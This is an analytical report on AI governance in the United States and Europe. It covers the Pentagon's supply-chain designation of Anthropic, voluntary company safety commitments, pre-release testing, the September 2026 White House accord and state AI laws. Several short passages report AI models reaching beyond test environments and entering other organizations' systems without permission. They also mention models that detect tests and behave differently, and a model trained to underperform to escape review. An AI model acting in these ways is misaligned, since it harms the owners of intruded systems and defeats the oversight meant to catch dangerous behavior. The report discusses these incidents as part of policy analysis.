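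Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing official policy, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused a statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary." Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She also held that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

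The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might prevent Claude from doing authorized work. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

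Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different wording of the two statutes. Lin was also judging broader measures, including the ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors. The courts also disagreed about which facts mattered. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, while the appeals court relied on the company's ability to train them and supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm noted that the government needed only one win to create serious risks for businesses that use Claude in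 federal work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

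As of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, unless the full court intervenes. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

The Pentagon did not need the designation to get AI without Anthropic's restrictions. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. Ending the agreement could have cost Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026, at least 20 times as much. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests how far the government went beyond what a dissatisfied customer could do.

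### Is model review still voluntary?

Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government review of advanced AI models and lets officials help choose which partners receive early access. Critics fear that officials could use this role against companies they dislike, such as by rejecting a company's preferred partners while approving a rival's. The reply is that the order creates no licensing power, so a company can decline the review and release its model anyway.

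The Anthropic dispute weakens this reply, because the Pentagon had no licensing power over Claude either. A company deciding whether to cooperate will consider everything the government might do to it, including through contracts and other agencies. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a fair process. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case, and their statements are better evidence that members were afraid than that they changed their behavior.

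But the dispute did not end voluntary cooperation. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and talked with White House officials about working together. Anthropic also kept its two restrictions and went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, by Freedom Bunker's account. A small developer that earned most of its income from military contractors might not have survived the same treatment, or been able to afford two lawsuits. So a review with no formal penalty for refusing may be voluntary for the largest companies but close to compulsory for others.

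If companies take part in the review out of fear, their consent does little to make it legitimate. The review could still protect the public by finding dangerous flaws, and its legitimacy would then depend on those results and on whether officials treated companies fairly.

### Telling pressure from coercion

Government pressure on firms is not always wrong, and models of bargaining under a threat of law depend on such pressure. A legislature that threatens a safety law has the power to pass it, aims it at the danger in question, applies it to every firm, debates it in public and leaves firms free to challenge it in court. These features suggest five tests for other kinds of pressure.

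Legal authority matters most. The government needs it both to carry out its threat and to seek what it demands. The fee for chip exports looks weak on this test because a statute seems to prohibit it. The Pentagon's designation is harder to judge because one court found that a statute authorized it and another found that a different statute did not.

The threat should also be related to the demand. A threat to end a contract if the supplier rejects its terms is closely related, but a threat to forbid other companies from doing unrelated business with that supplier is not. Lin similarly distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. In Columbia's case, the administration could point out that civil rights law makes equal treatment of students a condition of federal funding. But the law lets officials cut off funds only after a hearing, and only from the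 program in which they have found discrimination.

Equal treatment requires officials to make the same demand of comparable firms. The Pentagon meets this requirement fairly well, because Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. Punishing only the company that refuses is not in itself discrimination, but the punishment should be one that any company could expect for the same refusal.

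Publicity makes it possible to check whether the other tests are met, but only if officials publish their reasons and evidence as well as their threats. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures to millions of people on social media, and Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. But the company did not see the documents behind its designation until after it had sued.

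Access to a court has to come soon enough to be useful. Anthropic obtained its first order 17 days after suing, which limited the damage while the case continued. Quick access protects a firm that wants to fight, but it does nothing about a deal that suits both sides, such as the chip arrangement, unless someone outside the deal also has the right to sue.

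## What have frontier AI companies promised governments, and what have they done?

Frontier AI companies have made safety promises to governments at the White House and at an international summit, and some have let government scientists test their models before release. None of these arrangements carries a penalty of its own. They differ mainly in how precise the promises are and whether outsiders can tell if a company kept them.

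### The White House commitments of 2023

As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the Biden administration secured eight commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

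1. test their models for dangerous capabilities and other risks, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training
4. encourage outsiders to report security flaws, for example by offering rewards
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated images and audio
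6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

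The July version of the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company that never built such a model could have ignored much of the list without breaking its promises. In September the White House changed the threshold, so that the promises applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

To check compliance, Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They gave a company a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,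 Meta and Amazon.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This is one of the more important promises because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity measures for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. They found no evidence of any of the three at eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

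These scores measure what outsiders can confirm, which may be very different from what companies do. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the 16 companies build few models, so they have few weights to protect. But a company can usually disclose that it has an insider-threat program without helping a thief, and Wang and colleagues thought most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits.

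The high scores are also hard to interpret. A company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway, as many food companies did under England's Responsibility Deal. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, perhaps because they took the promises more seriously or because the promises described what they already did. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, publicly verifiable and suited to each company's role. They suggested, for instance, that companies publish a report after six months on what they had changed.

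### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced further promises from AI companies at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The signatories included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to describe the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. If a company couldn't keep the risks below that point, it promised not to develop or release the model. This promise went further than anything in the 2023 commitments. But each company set its own threshold, judged whether a model had crossed it, and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

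METR, an organization that tests AI models, found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, and gave them between 8% and 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

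Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their White House commitments, while SaferAI compared the frameworks with a standard that the companies had never agreed to meet. SaferAI's scores are much lower, but a company could score 20% and still have kept its Seoul promise, because the promise left so much to the company's judgment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can change a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and later treated it as its framework under the Seoul commitments. In the original policy, the company promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish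 safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic raised the free-riding problem when it argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it said, they would lose the chance to study the most advanced models, and the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic had gained trust from the original promise, then withdrew it as its models were becoming more dangerous and its competitors stronger. A company that had always meant to follow its competitors could have made the same promise and earned the same trust.

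Both arguments can be right. A pause by one of several evenly matched developers may achieve little, which suggests that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise. It could instead have promised to pause if its main competitors did the same. That would have put it at little competitive disadvantage and given the others a reason to join.

The change also exposed a weakness in the Seoul commitments. Governments had announced them, but revisions did not need any government's approval, and no government could insist on the earlier text. Anthropic published its reasons, though it was not required to.

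### Testing before release

Testing agreements let a government's own scientists examine a model, which is more useful to the government than a promise. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and continued its work.

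The tests have led to at least some improvements. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the center had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. According to the company, an attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of a user's session, and it fixed them within one business day. This is better evidence of a result than any score given to published documents, although it comes from OpenAI itself.

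However, the center can't stop a release, and it needs the company's cooperation to test the next model. A company that disliked an assessment could provide less access next time, so the center's staff have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, even if nobody makes a threat.

### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, brought intelligence and security agencies into this kind of testing. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes months of disagreement within the administration before the order. Some officials worried that new models would make cyberattacks much easier, especially after Anthropic gave about 50 organizations its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Others feared that safety reviews would hold back innovation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government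 90 days with a model, and the final order gave it 30.

The review works in four steps:

1. A developer chooses to submit a model for evaluation.
2. Agencies run classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes a classified threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners." The government helps to choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
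4. The developer decides whether and when to release the model more widely. The order authorizes no license or permit.

The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer a few days. The threshold also depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not reach it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centers don't depend on money from developers and already have secure facilities, though involving them would take extra time. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for choosing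 trusted partners, since the order contains none.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

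There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the review, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But this does not justify withholding the ordinary terms, such as how the agencies will protect a company's secrets or what a company can do if it disagrees with a decision. Outsiders who haven't read the framework also can't check whether companies have kept to it, so they couldn't repeat Wang and colleagues' study on it.

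### How companies wrote the White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026, began with one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he talked there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. This account relies on unnamed sources, but Semafor and Politico each had several. Two of Politico's sources said that officials also helped shape the text.

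In August, Zuckerberg had told Trump by phone that he opposed an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Politico reporting relayed by 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers pay for and that can fine or expel them, so even a regulator on this model would have been a form of industry self-regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September Washington was considering two possible regulators, both of which industry would run.

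A company supplied the draft of the AI accord, and the government reacted to it. This is a clear example of the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees considered the industry's main source of influence. The accord contains no promise to slow down together, although the leaders of five major developers signed it and a joint promise would have answered Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. This is unsurprising, since Zuckerberg thinks each company should set its own pace of development.

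### What the accord contains

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its roughly 300 words. The table lists the accord's four layers of control and some questions the wording leaves open. "Alignment" means a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Layer | What a company should do | What the wording leaves open |
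|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that they don't hack into other systems | Which findings should delay or end the release of a model |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of the people building the models |
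| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Who chooses the auditor, which tests it uses and who else sees its findings |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What counts as independent, and what happens if managers ignore the committee |

The auditor is the main advance on the 2023 commitments, under which companies promised outside testing of their models but no regular outside check on their controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Responsible Care had a similar flaw, because a chemical company could follow its codes without cutting much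 pollution.

In other ways the accord covers less than the 2023 commitments. None of its four layers includes protecting model weights, sharing information with the government or publishing safety reports. The results of the checks go to the company's own directors. A future compliance study would therefore have little to examine unless the companies published more than they promised.

The accord's most concrete requirement concerns hacking. Infosecurity Magazine noted that it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments, including four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems without permission. This requirement is unusually easy for outsiders to check because the owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion, though the accord gives the owner no right to complain to anyone.

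The wording is firmer than Connor Martin's criticism of "believe" and "should" implies, because those words apply to frontier companies in general. The signatories also declared that they would adopt the controls whether or not a law required it, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this." Hiring no auditor would clearly break that promise, but hiring a friendly auditor for a brief review might not.

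AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* also reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. The accord may therefore change little for these companies, though it could make existing practices harder to abandon. Zuckerberg called the text "a start." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

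### Who did not sign

Several executives who attended the White House lunch did not sign the accord that others agreed to there, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody from Apple attended, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

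The accord's general statements about what frontier companies should do cover Microsoft and Amazon, but neither has made a promise of its own under it, and it is unclear why. Both were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments and among the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study. They develop their own models and also provide much of the computing that other developers use.

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so the text it signed about monitoring models in training fits it less well than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia could have made a more useful promise about its main business, such as checking who ends up with its chips. Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for having companies with different roles make the same promises.

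### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no deadlines when the parties signed it. The first ones came 65 days later, on December 3, when the Trump administration's AI task force met the six signatories. The White House announced the results, which CNA reported, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* added some details:

| Deadline | Step | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
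| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Agreed |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim only |

The accord is easier to check because it sets dates. By early January, it should be possible to ask each company to name its auditor, and any company that can't will have to explain why. However, the wording comes from a White House statement, and the companies did not sign a new text.

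The weakest commitment concerns the board committee that is supposed to review compliance with all the others. Each company only aims to have its committee meet by the end of January, so missing that date would not break a promise. Even if the committee meets on time, it may have little to review. An auditor hired on December 31 would have had only a month to work, and the company might not have had the minimum standards in place for most of that month. The companies set no date for finishing an audit or publishing its results.

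The signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The forum is an odd choice because its membership, as listed by Wang and colleagues, included Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, but not xAI or Nvidia, which did. The larger concern is that the companies would help write the standards by which auditors judge them, and the accord does not require them to consult anyone else.

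### Who had the authority to agree?

All of these arrangements leave out many of the people they affect:

| Arrangement | Who took part | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | The Biden administration and 16 companies | Congress, most smaller developers and the public |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and 20 companies | Most other governments and the public |
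| Testing agreements, from 2024 | A government center and each company separately | Everyone else |
| Framework for early access, August 2026 | Federal agencies; three companies reviewed a draft | As far as is known, smaller developers and independent researchers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump, Johnson and technology executives | Smaller developers, workers, consumer groups and other governments |

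Being absent from the negotiations matters more in some of these cases than in others. A testing agreement mostly adds information and takes nothing from outsiders, so they have little to object to. The early-access framework affects companies that want to become trusted partners, because a bank or power company that gets a powerful model later has less time to repair the flaws the model can find. The accord could affect everyone exposed to these models if it reassures legislators enough to delay a law. AP reported that the meeting aimed to address Americans' fears about AI and that data centers had provoked opposition in many communities, but those communities had no representatives among the signatories.

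In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) offers a stricter way to judge these arrangements. He compared six ways of governing AI, from the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies, on six criteria from political theory. One criterion, legitimacy, requires an arrangement to provide public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Another, non-domination, requires that the people affected have some practical power to challenge decisions. He found that these two criteria were strained more consistently than others, such as whether anyone could correct or shut down a system. He judged the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six.

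The White House accord falls short of his criterion of accountability, which requires that someone can see what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Under the accord, a board committee receives the information, questions the managers and decides what to do. All three powers therefore stay inside the company, whose directors normally answer to its shareholders. Officials may ask questions at meetings, as they did in December, but the accord gives them no right to an answer.

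Rost made all his ratings himself, and he warned that other analysts might disagree. His six cases also can't show whether frontier AI is hard to govern because the models are so capable or because governments have so far chosen weak arrangements. Better design could fix weak arrangements, but perhaps not the problems caused by the models' capabilities. He points out that some recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. If so, even a diligent and independent auditor could approve a dangerous model.

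### The defense of voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary promises point first to speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord within a week, and the agencies finished their framework in 60 days. Negotiated rules at the EPA often took years, and frontier models change greatly in that time. But the accord was quick partly because it settled little. Its first deadlines fall three months after the ceremony, and no company has promised to complete an audit by a specific date.

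Developers know how their models work and what safeguards are practical, so officials can learn a great deal by testing models with them. But that expertise doesn't require companies to choose their own auditors or keep the findings to themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

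The defense depends most on legislative deadlock, since even a weak promise may be better than nothing if Congress can't pass a law. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in December 2026 described several bills, with proposals for independent testing and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include or whether a federal law should override state laws, and Trump opposed anything that might hold back the industry.

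The accord may not have been the best available bargain, even with Congress deadlocked. Only weeks before the lunch, Washington was considering two industry-run regulators. If the accord replaced a body that could have fined its members, the public may have lost by it. If Trump would never have accepted such a body, the accord was probably a small gain. Zuckerberg evidently took the possibility of such a body seriously enough to call the president about it.

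The deadlock may also be temporary. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and in an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has said that Congress will eventually need to legislate on AI safety. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The companies' minimum standards are due in the new Congress's first month, so legislators who want to act quickly may begin with rules that the companies wrote for themselves.

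## Can law make up for a government's weak bargaining position?

A statute can strengthen a government's position because a firm that rejects an agreement still has to obey the statute. But firms can also bargain over the statute's drafting, details and enforcement. For example, AI companies helped to shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and were free to refuse it, but those that refused still had to obey a binding law.

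### How Europe drafted its code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These duties are broad, so the act provided for a code of practice that would spell out how to meet them. If no adequate code was ready when the duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could write common rules itself. Companies therefore couldn't count on avoiding detailed rules by letting talks on the code fail.

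The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. From September 2024, they held plenary sessions and workshops where about 1,000 participants could give their views (Euronews, 2025). Participants could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups.

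In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quoted a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach." Civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform, according to a summary of the complaint in CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

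Access seems to have become more unequal as the text neared completion. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, so a powerful state was arguing on the companies' side.

The Commission described the drafting as inclusive and transparent, and it justified the separate workshops by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. In June the two campaign groups complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. They claimed the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

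The companies' expertise is a reason to consult them, but in a closed meeting nobody else can correct what they say. More open meetings would not have solved the whole problem. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some people who praised the drafting process for its openness still found it too fast and too technical to follow.

The complaint is better evidence of unequal access than of how much that access changed the code. When the code was finished, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She meant to promote the code, but the critics could have quoted the same words against it.

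### What does a company gain by signing?

The European Commission announced 26 signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice in August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). By September 2026 it listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

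Meta and xAI still have to obey the AI Act in full. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer outside the code must show by other means that it complies. The developer therefore has to design its own method and persuade officials that the method is good enough. A signatory can point to the code instead, a benefit that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) described as legal certainty. The Commission also acknowledged that signatories might need time to put every measure into practice.

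Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

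Enforcement affects whether companies sign the code, even if they are never fined. Suppose that following the code costs a developer €30 million a year, and that its own method would cost €20 million. If there is a 10% chance that the Commission will reject this method and impose a €200 million fine, the expected cost of staying outside the code is €40 million, so the developer signs. If the chance is only 2%, the expected cost falls to €24 million, and the developer is better off refusing. A lenient Commission would have more trouble keeping companies in the code, and might have to soften the next version to make signing worthwhile.

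Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, whatever access they had. It also shows the limit of a voluntary code, since a company that finds a measure too demanding can refuse to sign and argue about what the act's general wording requires. But the law reduced what Meta could gain by refusing, because the act still applied to it, whereas a company that refused to sign the White House accord took on no new duty.

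### How an American pledge can gain legal force

The accord has no statute of its own, but older laws can give some force to promises like those in it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers if it shows that the company made a claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer and that the claim mattered to the customer's choices. This would be easy if a company advertised an outside audit it never commissioned, but hard if it promised "appropriate" monitoring and did very little, because officials would first have to establish what the promise meant.

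The FTC's remedies are also limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main method of recovering customers' money through the courts. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, was for violating an order from 2012. So a company that breaks a promise for the first time mostly faces binding rules on its future conduct. Deception law also protects people as customers, so it does little for people who never used a product but are harmed by someone else's use of it.

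Negligence law can make a pledge matter even to companies that never made it, as Wildeford described in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Someone injured by an AI system may sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and courts often look at what similar companies do when they decide what care is reasonable. If most developers begin to test their models for a certain danger because they promised to, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself.

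The same reasoning can protect a company that does as little as its competitors. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but aren't bound by it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews could have avoided if they had carried working radios. The court held the company liable even though most tugs had none. A jury could likewise find that every AI developer was careless. But a developer that met its industry's standards would have a much better defense, so the companies now writing minimum standards under the accord have a reason to keep them modest.

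A government can also write safeguards into its contracts to buy AI. The supplier is then contractually bound to provide them, and may face a claim under the False Claims Act if it knowingly lies about them to get paid. This approach depends on the government wanting safeguards. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions on a model.

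A weakness of all these routes is that they work only after a company has made a promise, sold a product or hurt someone. A legislature can instead turn the promise into a duty that applies to every developer from a fixed date. Wildeford argued that this is a normal way for safety rules to develop, citing aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices later became the basis of federal regulation. He warned, however, that AI may be changing too fast for this gradual process.

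### From promises to state laws

Three American states have gone furthest in turning AI companies' promises into law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. All three require large developers to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes and to publish a safety framework, the kind of document companies had promised at the Seoul summit.

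*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared these laws with earlier bills and with companies' voluntary promises. It found that the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law.

California had first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have placed duties on developers, the companies that rent computing power to them, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Many companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement.

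Outside checks had a similar history. New York's bill at first required developers to let an outsider evaluate their safety work, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Both final laws only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois, however, made outside checks compulsory. A concession in one state therefore does not settle the matter everywhere, since Illinois legislators could build on the California and New York laws.

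A law that records existing practice also binds developers that never promised to follow it, so careful companies can worry less about competitors that ignore it. The law also makes it harder for a developer to abandon its promise quietly. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

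SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because a developer may still rewrite its framework. The law gives Californians a right to an explanation of the change, which Anthropic had offered anyway. To keep a particular safeguard in place, a legislature has to write it into the law, and companies fight such provisions hardest.

### Preemption as a bargain

State laws on frontier AI also gave Congress more to offer companies in a negotiation. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. (Economists use the word for a firm regulating itself to head off a law.) Technology companies want one national rule, so they may accept stricter federal duties in return for it. The stricter they expect state laws to become, the more valuable this trade is to them.

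State legislators have reason to resent the arrangement, because others would be trading away rules that the legislators wrote. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June 2026 opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

The Trump administration tried to preempt state AI laws without offering concessions in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December the president instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FTC later argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties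 group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Pressure worked in some states even though its legal basis was doubtful. The developer xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's bill on AI safety. The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. These states were also weaker parties, and they still had to bargain even though they had the power to legislate.

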